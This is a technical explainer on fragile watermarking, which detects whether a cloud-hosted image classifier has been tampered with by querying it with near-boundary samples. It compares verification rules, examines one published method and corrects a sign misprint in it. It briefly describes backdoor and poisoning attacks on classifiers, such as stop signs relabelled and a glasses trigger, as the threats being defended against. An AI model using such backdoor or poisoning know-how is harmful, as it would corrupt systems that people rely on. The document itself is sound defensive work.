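# Detecting tampering with a classifier by comparing its predictions on watermark samples and fragile samples

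## What the check protects and the terms it uses

A company trains a program to recognise traffic signs in photographs and uploads it to a cloud provider, which runs it and charges a fee per query. After that, the company can only send the program an image and read the label it returns, such as "stop" or "speed limit 100". The numbers that determine those labels are stored on the provider's machines. Some months later, the company wants to know whether those numbers have changed since it uploaded them.

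Fragile watermarking methods detect whether a classifier has been altered after its owner uploads it to the cloud. Before the upload, the owner prepares a few images whose labels are likely to change if the classifier's numerical parameters change even slightly, and stores the label that the unaltered classifier gives each image. Later, the owner sends the same images to the cloud and checks whether any labels differ from the stored ones.

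The host is the party that runs the program. The verifier, usually the owner and sometimes an auditor, sends the images and judges the answers. The verifier has black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and see outputs but can't see anything inside the program. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the same ability as an attacker capability called "query access", so the verifier has no more access than any paying customer.

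Commercial arrangements can involve more parties than this. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) describes four roles: a developer who builds the model, an agent who sells access to it, a service provider who hosts it, and clients who query it. The model can change on its way to the host, in the host's storage, or after deployment. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) includes a dishonest host among the possible culprits, in which case the host also answers the verifier's queries.

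### Classifiers, scores and the decision boundary

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, its classes. A neural network does this by arithmetic. The image enters as a list of pixel values, and each layer of the network multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights and biases together are the parameters, which training sets and which ought to stay put afterwards. The last layer produces one score per class, zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

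pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

By convention, the classifier's outputs for each class are called its probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest probability. Some hosts return all the probabilities, while others return only the label, which gives the verifier the least information.

Suppose a three-class model gives a clear photograph of a stop sign scores of 2.0 for "stop", 1.0 for "speed limit" and 0.1 for "yield", which correspond to probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. If someone alters the model's parameters so that the "stop" score drops by 0.1, the photograph still gets the label "stop", so a verifier who sees only the label can't detect the change. But if another image has scores of 1.50 for "stop" and 1.45 for "speed limit", the same drop changes its label.

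That second image lies close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest score. Changing the parameters moves the boundary, usually slightly, and an input changes label when the boundary passes over it. An input right beside the boundary is therefore far better for detecting such changes than one deep inside its class.

Few natural images lie that close, so the owner has to make some, using a technique from research on attacks. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to alter the model's output. Attackers use it to make an unaltered model give a wrong label. He and colleagues compare the two uses. An attacker changes the input while the parameters θ stay fixed, so that f_θ(x + Δx) ≠ f_θ(x). For the integrity check, the owner perturbs an input in advance to make z′ and then keeps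 z′ fixed. The aim is for a change in the parameters to change the model's output on z′, so that f_θ(z′) ≠ f_{θ+Δθ}(z′).

### What counts as tampering

Tampering here means any change to the parameters that the owner did not authorise. Five kinds recur in the literature:

- Fine-tuning on poisoned data continues the training of a finished model on examples chosen to teach it a particular error.
- Backdoor insertion alters the parameters so that any input carrying a chosen pattern, the trigger, gets the attacker's label, while other inputs keep their usual ones.
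- Pruning removes parameters, typically those that contribute least, to make the model smaller.
- Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits.
- Replacement puts a simpler and cheaper model behind the same address.

An attacker who poisons a classifier or plants a backdoor in it wants wrong answers only on chosen inputs. A poisoning attack that He and colleagues reproduced on a classifier for more than 40 kinds of German traffic sign made it misclassify 98.6% of stop signs, while its accuracy on the other signs stayed the same. They illustrate a backdoor with a face-recognition model that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one particular man. NIST credits Gu and colleagues with the first backdoor attack of this type, BadNets, in 2017.

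Pruning, quantisation and replacement mostly save the host money, and researchers disagree somewhat about how much they matter. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, treat backdoors and poisoning as the main threats, arguing that an attacker can do little with compression. He and colleagues see these changes as a breach of contract, since the customer pays for more than the host delivers. Compression is hard for any check to detect because it is meant to leave the model's answers unchanged. He and colleagues cite a result in which it shrank a well-known image model, VGG-16, by a factor of 49 with a 0.33% loss in accuracy.

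### When a hash will do

Software distributors long ago solved a similar problem with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from the bytes of a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different string. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that applies hashing to models. The publisher lists every file in the model bundle with its hash and signs the list with a private key. A recipient who has the files can recompute the hashes and check the signature with the public key to learn whether anything differs.

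A verifier who can read the file that the service actually loads should check its hash instead of using fragile samples. The hash check detects every change to the file, however small, and requires no queries.

The cloud customer cannot read that file. The host could compute the hash and report it, but a dishonest host can report the hash of the original, which it has had since the upload. Asking for the model back does not help either because, as He and colleagues point out, the host can return the original file while serving a different one. In both cases, a matching hash does not show which model the service is running. A hash computed by the host is good evidence if the customer trusts the host and fears only interference on the network or in storage, but it is very weak evidence if the host itself is a suspect.

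Hashes can also be a nuisance because they change even when an edit is harmless. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) mentions that editing a comment inside a model file doesn't affect how the model works, but the edit still changes the hash.

### Why ordinary test images make poor probes

The verifier could instead send a batch of test images and compare the answers with the original model's. This may be enough to detect a crude replacement, but it works badly against subtler tampering because the attacker has tried to keep ordinary answers unchanged. A backdoor is even harder to detect because only inputs that carry the trigger reveal it, and the verifier does not know the trigger. Sending the entire training set would improve the odds, but it would be expensive because hosts charge by the query.

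He et al. tested how often two images would expose the tampering in their poisoned traffic-sign model, counting it as exposed if at least one of the two labels changed. Two ordinary images exposed it in 10.6% of trials, while two specially prepared images did so in nearly all of them.

Yin and colleagues used a harsher test. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to all the parameters, far too little to serve any attacker's purpose. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the noise changed the labels of 0.05% of ordinary test images and 70% of the prepared ones. A verifier who picked 100 ordinary test images at random would have about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing any label change. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 1.47% and 22%, so a verifier using only one prepared image on that dataset would miss the change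 nearly four times out of five.

These two experiments report different quantities that are easy to confuse. Yin and colleagues measure the share of samples whose labels change, while the experiment by He and colleagues measures the share of trials in which a whole set of samples detects the tampering. The second figure rises as the set grows.

The papers differ in their vocabulary as well as their statistics. The table sets one term for each thing and lists some of the names the papers use instead.

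| Term | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark sample | The original input from which the owner derives a fragile sample; the intact model usually classifies it with confidence, that is, with one probability well above the rest | "Normal sample" in Yin and colleagues |
| Fragile sample | A slightly perturbed copy of a watermark sample, placed so that small parameter changes alter its predicted label | "Sensitive sample" in He and colleagues, "encysted sample" in Wang and colleagues; elsewhere "fingerprint" or "trigger" |
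| Watermarked classifier | A classifier with a stored set of samples and labels for checking it | "Watermarked model" |
| Recorded label | The label that the intact model gave a sample, stored before deployment | |
| Returned label | The label that the deployed model gives the same sample at the time of the check | |
| Flip | A returned label that differs from the recorded label | |
| Flip rate | The share of samples that flip under a given change to the model | "Change rate" in Yin and colleagues |

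"Trigger" means the attacker's secret pattern in papers on backdoors, but the defender's test image in some papers on fragile watermarks. "Watermarked" can also mislead, because it suggests that the owner has put something into the model. Some methods do retrain the classifier to fit the samples. Others, including that of Yin and colleagues, leave every parameter unchanged and only search for suitable inputs. In those methods, the "watermark" consists entirely of images and labels in the owner's files.

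### Robust and fragile watermarks

A fragile watermark is designed to change when someone modifies the model, so that the owner can detect tampering. Most work on watermarking models instead aims for robust watermarks, which let an owner prove that a stolen model is theirs. These have to survive modification because a thief will probably modify the model.

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) describes a robust watermark. The owner picks a string of bits and a secret matrix X, and adds a term to the training objective that pushes the parameters w of one layer towards encoding the string. To read bit j, the owner computes Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ and records a 1 if the sum is zero or more and a 0 otherwise. Because each bit depends on many parameters, damage to some of them may not change the bit. The complete string was still readable after 65% of the parameters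 were pruned.

This watermark is useful in an ownership dispute but can't be used to check for tampering, because a model that has lost most of its parameters would still pass. Anyone judging a report that a deployed model "still carries its watermark" therefore needs to know which kind of watermark it was. Reading this one also requires access to the parameters, which cloud customers do not have.

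Other ownership schemes query the model with perturbed inputs much like fragile samples, but the two kinds of sample differ in how far they should be from the decision boundary. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) treats that distance as the central design problem. An ownership sample's label changes when a thief modifies the model if the sample is too near the boundary. If it is too far away, unrelated models may give it the same label, which would make it useless for identifying the owner. The paper derives a range of distances that avoids both failures. The lower limit doesn't apply to fragile samples, which should be as near the boundary as possible.

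Watermarks for proving ownership came first. Uchida and colleagues describe their 2017 paper as the first attempt to embed a watermark in a deep neural network. He, Zhang and Lee released their sensitive samples as a preprint in 2018 and published them at a computer-vision conference in 2019, and Gao and colleagues date the use of fragile marks to verify integrity from that year. More fragile watermarks for classifiers followed from 2020 on. That year, Guan and colleagues hid a hash of the model in its own parameters, so a verifier must be able to read the parameters to check it. Aramoon and colleagues proposed test inputs near the decision boundary in 2021, and a 2022 method by Yin and two co-authors generated such inputs without access to the parameters. The 2023 method of Yin and colleagues perturbs ordinary training images. Gao, Cheng and Yin released their survey as a preprint in 2024,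 when they counted nearly 20 significant works, including some of their own. The journal version, *A survey of fragile model watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2026), appeared in *Signal Processing* in January 2026. Most of the methods in the preprint were built and tested on image classifiers, and Gao and colleagues call there for work on text, audio and video.

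## Which two predictions are compared

A verifier who has a watermark sample x and the fragile sample x′ made from it can work with four predictions, two from the intact model f₀ and two from the deployed model f₁. In this section, f(x) means the label that model f gives x, not its list of probabilities.

| | Intact model, before the upload | Deployed model, at the time of the check |
|---|---|---|
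| Watermark sample | f₀(x) | f₁(x) |
| Fragile sample | f₀(x′) | f₁(x′) |

The owner can compute f₀(x) and f₀(x′) before the upload and store them. The verifier gets f₁(x) and f₁(x′) by querying the host. There are two plausible ways to check the model with these labels:

- Rule (a) compares f₀(x′) with f₁(x′). The verifier sends the fragile sample and checks whether the returned label equals the recorded one.
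- Rule (b) compares f₁(x) with f₁(x′). The verifier sends both images to the deployed model and checks whether they get the same label.

Rule (a) is the better choice. Rule (b) needs no stored labels, but it is valid only if the owner made the fragile sample in a particular way, and even then it misses some very large changes.

The fragile sample x′ flips if f₁(x′) ≠ f₀(x′), and the watermark sample x flips if f₁(x) ≠ f₀(x). The two samples disagree if the deployed model gives them different labels. Disagreement alone is not a flip, because both labels come from the same model.

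For a set of n samples s₁, …, sₙ, the flip rate is the share that flip:

flip rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f₁(sᵢ) ≠ f₀(sᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they are the same. Yin and colleagues use this formula to measure sensitivity. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019), an early paper on detecting tampering through queries alone, defines the difference between two models on a set of inputs in the same way.

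Researchers measure how sensitive their samples are by tampering with a copy of a model and calculating the flip rate. A deployed model simply passes or fails, and in the published procedures one flip is enough to fail it. A model with one flip among 100 samples, a flip rate of 1%, fails just as a model with 70 flips does. Whether something other than tampering could cause a flip is a separate question.

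### Words and symbols in Yin and colleagues

The paper by Yin and colleagues could easily lead a reader to believe in rule (b). They write that, to verify a model, they compare "the predicted result of the original sample" with that of the fragile sample. Taken literally, this means comparing the predictions on x and x′. The sentence appears in both the method section and the caption of the diagram that outlines the method.

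The symbols in the same sentence describe a different comparison. One of the two results is f′ₚ(x′; W), the deployed model's output on the fragile sample. The other is y′. The paper's Algorithm 1, which makes the fragile samples, defines y′ in its last step as the class that the intact model ranks highest for x′. In the notation used here, y′ is f₀(x′), so the comparison is rule (a).

Their verification procedure, Algorithm 2, leaves no doubt:

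1. Take the stored fragile samples and their recorded labels.
2. Send a fragile sample to the deployed model.
3. If the returned label differs from the recorded label, stop and return "False", meaning that someone has altered the model.
4. Otherwise, go on to the next sample.
5. If every sample has matched, return "True".

This procedure doesn't use the watermark samples. It takes one query per fragile sample, or fewer in total if a flip comes early, whereas rule (b) would take two queries per pair. The abstract and the caption of another figure also describe rule (a). In that caption, the user compares the predicted label with "the previous label". The phrase "original sample" is probably a slip.

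In the same passage, Yin and colleagues also write loosely that the model has changed if the two results "differ significantly". This suggests a threshold, but Algorithm 2 has none, since two labels are either the same or different.

Anyone judging someone else's check should therefore ask which labels the verifier compared, because "the original and fragile predictions matched" could describe either rule.

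### One input, two models

The two rules differ in the same way as the two uses of perturbed inputs described earlier. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 conference version of He, Zhang and Lee's preprint, summarizes this difference in a table. An adversarial example involves two inputs and one model, while a sensitive sample involves one input and two models.

Rule (b) makes the adversarial comparison, between the deployed model's predictions on an image x and on a slightly perturbed copy x′. If f₁(x) and f₁(x′) differ, the model's decision boundary passes between the two images. The intact model's boundary may have passed between them too, so the verifier can't conclude that the parameters have changed without knowing how the intact model labelled the same images.

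Other papers that define the test formally all use rule (a). In their experiments, He and colleagues count a detection as successful if the compromised model gives at least one sample a different top label than the correct model does. Their "fingerprint" of a model is the sensitive samples together with the correct model's outputs. Wang and colleagues consider a model not intact if any returned label differs from the recorded one. Le Merrer and Trédan store the recorded labels as a "response vector" and compare it with the vector the deployed model returns.

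Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, apply the same rule. They consider a model untampered if all its returned labels match those of the intact model, and flag it otherwise. They also list Yin and colleagues' method among those that verify a model by its top labels. In their survey, Gao and colleagues find several experimental designs for testing sensitivity, such as repeating one attack many times or fine-tuning a model continuously and watching the samples. In every design, researchers look for changes in the samples' own labels.

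Theory supports this choice. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that someone who sees only labels can distinguish two models if and only if the models label some input differently. A verifier that could apply rule (a) to every possible input would therefore detect every change that labels can reveal. Nobody can send that many queries, so the owner tries to find a few inputs whose labels are likely to flip.

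### The recorded label can be wrong

Under rule (a), a model counts as untampered if every returned label matches its recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. Bai and colleagues call the recorded labels, which are the intact model's answers, "ground-truth labels". This could mislead, because the term usually means the correct answers according to a human annotator.

The intact model may well mislabel a fragile sample, since the owner has placed it near the model's decision boundary. Suppose the owner perturbs a photograph of a stop sign and the intact model labels the result "yield", which becomes the recorded label. If the hosted model later returns "stop", it fails the check even though "stop" is correct.

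For this reason, the owner should record the intact model's prediction on the finished fragile sample rather than copy the source image's label. Preferably, the owner should run the model on the exact file that the verifier will send, since saving an image can round its pixel values and move it across the decision boundary.

### A two-weight example

Consider a classifier whose inputs are pairs of numbers (a, b). It computes the score 2a − b and answers "A" if the score is above zero and "B" otherwise. The watermark sample x = (1.00, 1.00) has a score of 1.00. Lowering a to 0.51 gives a fragile sample x′ = (0.51, 1.00) with a score of 0.02. The intact model labels both "A", and the owner records both labels. (The perturbation is large here because there are only two numbers to change. In an image, the owner can spread much smaller changes over thousands of pixels.)

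The table shows what happens if the host runs the intact model or one of three altered ones.

| Score on the deployed model | Watermark sample x | Fragile sample x′ | Rule (a) | Rule (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a − b (intact) | 1.00, "A" | 0.02, "A" | Pass | Pass |
| 1.95a − b | 0.95, "A" | −0.0055, "B" | Alarm | Alarm |
| 2.05a − b | 1.05, "A" | 0.0455, "A" | Pass | Pass |
| 2a − b − 2 | −1.00, "B" | −1.98, "B" | Alarm | Pass |

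Reducing the first weight from 2 to 1.95 flips the prediction for only the fragile sample x′, and both rules detect the change. The prediction for x′ flips once the weight falls to about 1.96, a reduction of 2%. The prediction for the watermark sample doesn't flip until the weight falls to 1, half its original value.

Raising the weight to 2.05 is an equally large change, but it doesn't flip the label of x′ because it moves the boundary away from x′. A fragile sample on the other side of the boundary would reveal the change. For example, (0.49, 1.00) scores −0.02 on the intact model, which makes it a "B", and 0.0045 after the change, which makes it an "A". Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, make fragile samples in pairs for this reason, one on each side of the boundary. The two samples in a pair have different labels on the intact model,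 so a disagreement between them doesn't indicate tampering. The method detects tampering when either sample's own label changes, which is rule (a) applied to each.

The offset of −2 in the last row lowers every score by 2 and flips both samples to "B". Rule (a) detects the change because the recorded label of x′ was "A". Rule (b) misses it because the two samples still agree. A smaller offset of −0.5 would have flipped only x′, and both rules would have detected it. For negative offsets, rule (b) works only from −0.02 until just before −1, where x flips too. A verifier who relied on rule (b) could therefore catch a modest change but miss one that severely damaged the model.

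This assumes that the host returns only labels. If it also returned probabilities, the verifier could detect the change to 2.05. Taking the score as the difference between the two classes' logits, softmax gives a probability of "A" that rises from 0.505 to 0.511 for x′ and from 0.731 to 0.741 for x. The verifier still compares one input's outputs on two models, but the owner has to store the original probability as well as the label.

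Seeing more than the top label can help a lot. When He and colleagues used one sensitive sample to check a face-recognition model with a backdoor, they missed the tampering in 5.93% of trials if they saw only the top label. They missed it in 0.43% if they also saw that label's probability to two decimal places, and in 0.00% if they saw the top three labels without probabilities. Still, a verifier can't count on getting more than the top label, so researchers continue to design methods that need nothing else. For example, *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as "hard-label" tampering detection, meaning that it uses only the label.

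### When the two samples should agree

Rule (b) works only if the intact model gives both samples the same label, f₀(x′) = f₀(x). In that case, if the deployed model gives them different labels, at least one label must have flipped, because if neither had, f₁(x) = f₀(x) = f₀(x′) = f₁(x′). If the intact model gives the samples different labels, rule (b) raises a false alarm every time the verifier runs it on an untouched model.

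The condition can easily fail. Two or more classes nearly tie on a fragile sample, and which one is slightly ahead may depend on where the search stopped. Yin and colleagues trace one CIFAR-10 image through their procedure. At first, the model confidently assigns it to class 8. After 500 rounds of perturbation, the model's prediction is split among classes 0, 1, 8 and 9, and by the end it is split among all ten. Algorithm 1 then stores whichever class is ahead, without checking that it is the class of the source image.

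If all ten classes were equally likely to be predicted for a fragile sample, one in ten fragile samples would keep the label of its watermark sample. Rule (b) would then raise an alarm on 90% of pairs from an intact model. The real share that keep their labels may be higher, since each image starts well inside its own class, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

The other methods that perturb an image step by step don't guarantee it either. He and colleagues limit the range of the pixel values and the size of the perturbation, but not the label. Bai and colleagues' 2024 method perturbs the image until a chosen number of classes are about equally probable. By default, these are the classes with the highest probabilities on the source image, so they include its label, but any of the others may end up with the highest probability.

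Some methods deliberately push x′ across the boundary, which reverses the meaning of rule (b). One of the algorithms in Le Merrer and Trédan perturbs test images and keeps only those that the intact model then labels differently. The intact model therefore gives x and x′ different labels, and matching labels suggest tampering. In the example, the intact model labels x "A" and the point (0.49, 1.00) "B". After the first weight rises to 2.05, the model labels both "A". A verifier who took matching labels as a sign that the model was intact would pass the altered model and fail the intact one.

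A single batch can also contain both kinds. Wang and colleagues call a fragile sample "inner" if the intact model gives it the same label as its source image and "outer" if the label differs. Random noise determines which kind each sample is. With such a batch, the verifier needs the intact model's labels to tell whether a given pair should agree, and anyone who has those labels can use rule (a).

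In other cases, there is no watermark sample to compare with. Another algorithm in Le Merrer and Trédan creates images by setting each pixel to black or white at random, so rule (b) can't be applied to them. Rule (a) works for these images as it does for all the others.

An owner who wants f₀(x′) = f₀(x) has to enforce it while making the fragile sample. The owner can do this easily by checking the label after every step and keeping the last version that still has the label of x, or by discarding samples that end up with another label.

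But enforcing it means discarding useful samples, which matters most if the host may have replaced the model altogether. If the replacement is an unrelated but accurate classifier, its boundary lies elsewhere, and x′ looks almost exactly like x, so it will probably label both images correctly. If the intact model did too, neither sample flips, and the replacement passes under both rules. A fragile sample that the intact model labelled incorrectly would be more useful, because an accurate replacement will probably label it correctly, which counts as a flip. An owner who stores labels can keep samples of both kinds, whereas rule (b) would require throwing away the ones most likely to expose a replacement.

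### Storing both labels

The owner should store both f₀(x) and f₀(x′), and the verifier should compare each with the deployed model's label for the same image. When the condition for rule (b) holds, any disagreement between the deployed model's labels for x and x′ means that at least one of them has changed. Comparing both labels with the stored ones therefore detects everything that rule (b) would detect, with the same two queries. It also detects tampering that changes both to the same new label, and it works whether or not the two original labels agreed.

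To save queries, the verifier can send only the fragile samples at first and add the watermark samples after a flip. Detection relies mostly on the fragile samples, and the watermark samples mainly help explain what happened. Each pair has four possible outcomes. The column for rule (b) assumes the intact model gave both samples the same label.

| Watermark label | Fragile label | Rule (b) | Likeliest reading |
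|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Pass | The model is intact, or the change did not affect these samples |
| Kept | Changed | Alarm | A small change to the parameters, such as fine-tuning, a backdoor or compression |
| Changed | Changed | Pass if the two new labels are the same, otherwise alarm | A large change, such as a replacement, or an attack on the class that x belongs to |
| Changed | Kept | Alarm | A mistake in the records or the queries; failing that, a change confined to the region around x, or an attacker who had the fragile sample and preserved its label |

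When an attacker tries to keep a classifier's ordinary predictions unchanged, the sign of tampering is that the watermark sample keeps its label while the fragile sample's label changes. In their paper on sample pairs, Gao and colleagues planted backdoors in three classifiers and compared ordinary validation images with fragile samples made by the method of Yin and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the predicted label changed for 0.86% of the ordinary images and 62.46% of the fragile samples. The figures were 0.00% and 46.47% on German traffic signs, and 3.20% and 27.47% on photographs of 102 kinds of flower.

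The same figures show why one pair of samples is not enough. On the flower photographs, nearly three-quarters of the fragile samples kept their labels even though the model had a backdoor. In a test with a single pair, both samples would most often have kept their labels.

Both labels change more often as the tampering gets heavier. Yin and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the parameters of a TinyImageNet classifier, which flipped the labels of 13.49% of ordinary test images and 94% of fragile samples. They report the two rates separately rather than pair by pair, but if ordinary test images behave like watermark samples, both labels flip in between 7.49% and 13.49% of pairs. The upper limit is the rate at which watermark samples flip, and the lower limit is that rate minus the 6% of fragile samples that kept their labels. With the weaker noise described earlier,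 a tenth as strong, both labels could flip in at most 1.47% of pairs.

These limits probably overstate the overlap, because test images include some that the model was already unsure about, while owners usually start from images it classifies with confidence. So under light tampering, the watermark sample's label would seldom change along with the fragile sample's and cause rule (b) to miss the flip. The rule's more serious faults are that it raises false alarms when the two samples never agreed and can miss drastic changes. Le Merrer and Trédan compressed one digit classifier more and more until it had lost about 30% of its accuracy, by which point roughly three in ten ordinary images must have changed label.

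If both labels have changed, the verifier should check the other watermark samples before concluding that the whole model has changed. One of the poisoning attacks by He and colleagues made a classifier label 87.3% of stop signs as "speed limit 100". If x is a stop sign, this attack will probably change the labels of both x and x′, even if the classifier still recognises the other signs. Label changes confined to the watermark samples of one class suggest a targeted attack, while changes across many classes suggest that the model was replaced or that an error is affecting every query, such as resizing the images to the wrong dimensions.

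The watermark sample's label should rarely change while the fragile sample's label stays the same. In the two-weight example, x's score is fifty times that of x′, so a boundary that gradually moves towards the two samples reaches x′ first. To change only x's label, the attacker has to alter the model drastically, for example by changing the first weight from 2 to −1 and the second from −1 to 1, and then subtracting 0.2, which makes the score −a + b − 0.2. This new score is −0.20 for x and 0.29 for x′. In a real classifier, boundaries curve and x may lie near a different one, so a less extreme change could have the same effect. Even so, if only one pair shows this outcome, a mix-up between two files or two labels is a more likely explanation than tampering.

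If the watermark label changes but the fragile label doesn't in several pairs, the verifier should consider whether the fragile samples have leaked. Bai and colleagues tested attackers who had collected fragile samples and altered the model while keeping its labels on them unchanged. Those samples eventually stopped detecting tampering, but an attacker who preserves only the fragile labels may still change the watermark labels. This is the only outcome in which applying rule (a) to the fragile sample alone passes a model that the watermark label would have exposed.

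The log of a check should contain all four labels for every pair and the exact image files, so that a reviewer can later apply either rule and work out which one the verifier used.

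## Turning a watermark sample into a fragile sample

To make a fragile sample, Yin and colleagues start from an ordinary training image and change its pixels a little at a time until the classifier gives every class about the same probability. They got the idea from watching classifiers train. The classifiers labeled some training images correctly after one round of training, incorrectly after the next, and correctly again later. The probabilities for these images were more even across the classes than for images that are easy to learn. Someone who starts from a finished model can't find such images by watching it train, so the method makes them instead.

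### Measuring how undecided the classifier is

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities that the model gives the n classes for some image. The method takes their mean and then a kind of variance:

E(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ

D(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ (pᵢ − E(p))²

The probabilities sum to one, so their mean is 1/n for every image. D is zero only if every class has a probability of 1/n, and it is largest when one class has all the probability.

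Suppose a three-class model gives a watermark sample probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The mean is 1/3, so

D = 0.90 × (0.567)² + 0.07 × (−0.263)² + 0.03 × (−0.303)² ≈ 0.297

After the owner has changed the pixels, the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33:

D = 0.34 × (0.0067)² + 0.33 × (−0.0033)² + 0.33 × (−0.0033)² ≈ 0.000022

D is now about 13,000 times smaller, although the class that was ahead at the start is still just ahead.

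D differs slightly from the usual variance, which would multiply each squared difference by 1/n instead of pᵢ and give 0.161 before and 0.000022 after. In their survey, Gao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2023 method, state the aim as minimising the usual variance. Both versions reach their minimum at the same even split, so the choice rarely matters. In the printed version, however, classes with tiny probabilities contribute almost nothing to D. If more than three-quarters of the classes are tied and the rest are near zero, D at first rises when one of the rest gains probability, so the search can get stuck. A tie among nine classes out of ten is still good for detecting tampering, but an owner writing new code might as well use the usual variance, which doesn't have this problem.

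### Why a near-tie flips easily

Tampering flips a label when it lowers the top class's score relative to the runner-up's by more than the gap between them. Under softmax, this gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. In the example, it is ln(0.90/0.07) ≈ 2.55 for the watermark sample and ln(0.34/0.33) ≈ 0.03 for the fragile sample, so a change about 85 times smaller is enough to flip the fragile sample's label.

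Tampering is also more likely to change a sample's label when more classes are tied. If tampering adds a random amount to each class's score, independently and with the same spread, and these amounts are much larger than the gaps between the tied scores, then each of the k tied classes is equally likely to end up with the highest score. The recorded label therefore stays the same with probability 1/k. It changes half the time with two tied classes, two-thirds of the time with three, and 90% of the time with ten. Bai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different measure of sensitivity, the expected divergence between the probabilities before and after tampering. If tampering is equally likely to shift the boundary in any direction, this divergence is log k for a sample tied among k classes, which also increases with k.

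Flattening the probabilities closes the gap, but it doesn't make the scores more sensitive to changes in the parameters. Gao and colleagues object that a sample made this way may lie near part of the boundary that hardly moves when the parameters change. Several rival methods therefore also search for inputs whose scores respond strongly to such changes.

### Changing the pixels

To lower D, the owner has to know which way to move each pixel. The gradient of D with respect to the image, written ∇ₓD, gives this information. It contains one number per pixel value, which is positive if raising that value would raise D and negative if raising it would lower D. (A colour pixel has three values, one each for red, green and blue.) The method uses only the sign of each number and moves every value by the same small step, ε. The full procedure, with one correction explained below, is:

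1. Pick a training image at random and make a copy, x′.
2. Run x′ through the model and compute D from the probabilities.
3. Compute the gradient of D with respect to each pixel value of x′.
4. Subtract ε from every value whose gradient is positive, and add ε to every value whose gradient is negative.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, which was 10,000 in the experiments.
6. Store x′ and the label that the model now ranks highest for it.

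Step 4 as a formula, with W for the model's parameters and f(x′; W) for its probabilities, is

x′ ← x′ − ε · sign(∇ₓ′ D(f(x′; W)))

Yin and colleagues set the step size ε to 0.0001 for TinyImageNet and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and to 0.00001 for the two CIFAR datasets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the larger step is about a fortieth of a level. Over 10,000 rounds, a CIFAR pixel can change by at most 0.1, or about 25 levels, but with the larger step a pixel could in principle cross the whole range. The printed algorithm has no other limit on the total change and doesn't keep the values between 0 and 1, so an owner should add both restrictions.

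Because every step is the same size, the image never settles at the minimum but jumps back and forth around it. A smaller ε brings it closer but takes more rounds. MNIST images converged by about round 4,000, and larger images took longer. Running all 10,000 rounds on a single TinyImageNet image took about 160 seconds on an Nvidia 2070 card, so making 100 samples one after another would take nearly four and a half hours. Processing them together is much faster. On a newer card, Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds on 150 images in about 14 seconds with a small network and about three minutes with a large one, after reducing each model's output to two classes.

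### The plus sign in the printed formula

In the paper, the update has a plus sign in both the equation and Algorithm 1, where the formula above has a minus. Adding the sign of the gradient raises D, but the stated aim is to lower it.

In the three-class example, suppose for simplicity that the image has only three pixels, whose values are the class scores. At probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the gradient of D is positive for the first pixel and negative for the other two. With a step of 0.1, the printed formula raises the first score and lowers the others, which increases the top probability from 0.90 to 0.917 and D from 0.297 to 0.319. With a minus sign, the top probability falls to 0.881 and D to 0.272.

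The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. The plots in the same paper show D falling and the probabilities becoming more even, so the code that Yin and colleagues ran must have used gradient descent. The plus sign may come from the literature on adversarial attacks, where the attacker usually adds the sign of the gradient to increase the model's error.

Implementing the algorithm as printed will produce images that the model is even more confident about than it was at the start. The mistake could easily go unnoticed because the intact model would pass the check as expected, but so would most tampered models. The owner can catch the mistake by printing the top two probabilities every few hundred rounds and checking that they converge.

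### What access the method requires

Neither "decision-based" nor "black-box" is a good description of how the samples are made, though Yin and colleagues use both terms because the method relies only on the probabilities that the model returns.

The terms come from research on attacks, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) classify in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* by what the attacker needs to see. A gradient-based attack uses detailed information about the model, including gradients with respect to the input. A score-based attack estimates the gradient numerically from the model's probabilities or scores. A decision-based attack uses only the final answer, such as the top label. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, still makes the same distinction between scores and decisions. By these definitions, a method that computes D from probabilities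 can't be decision-based.

The method would be score-based if the owner estimated the gradient from the probabilities alone. The simplest way is to change each pixel value slightly in turn, query the model again, and see how D changes. A TinyImageNet image has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 values in total. Each round would therefore take 12,289 queries, including one for the unchanged image, and 10,000 rounds on a single sample would take about 123 million. Attackers can estimate a gradient with fewer queries, but they still need a large number. The host would also have to return very precise probabilities, because changing one pixel value by 0.0001 barely affects them.

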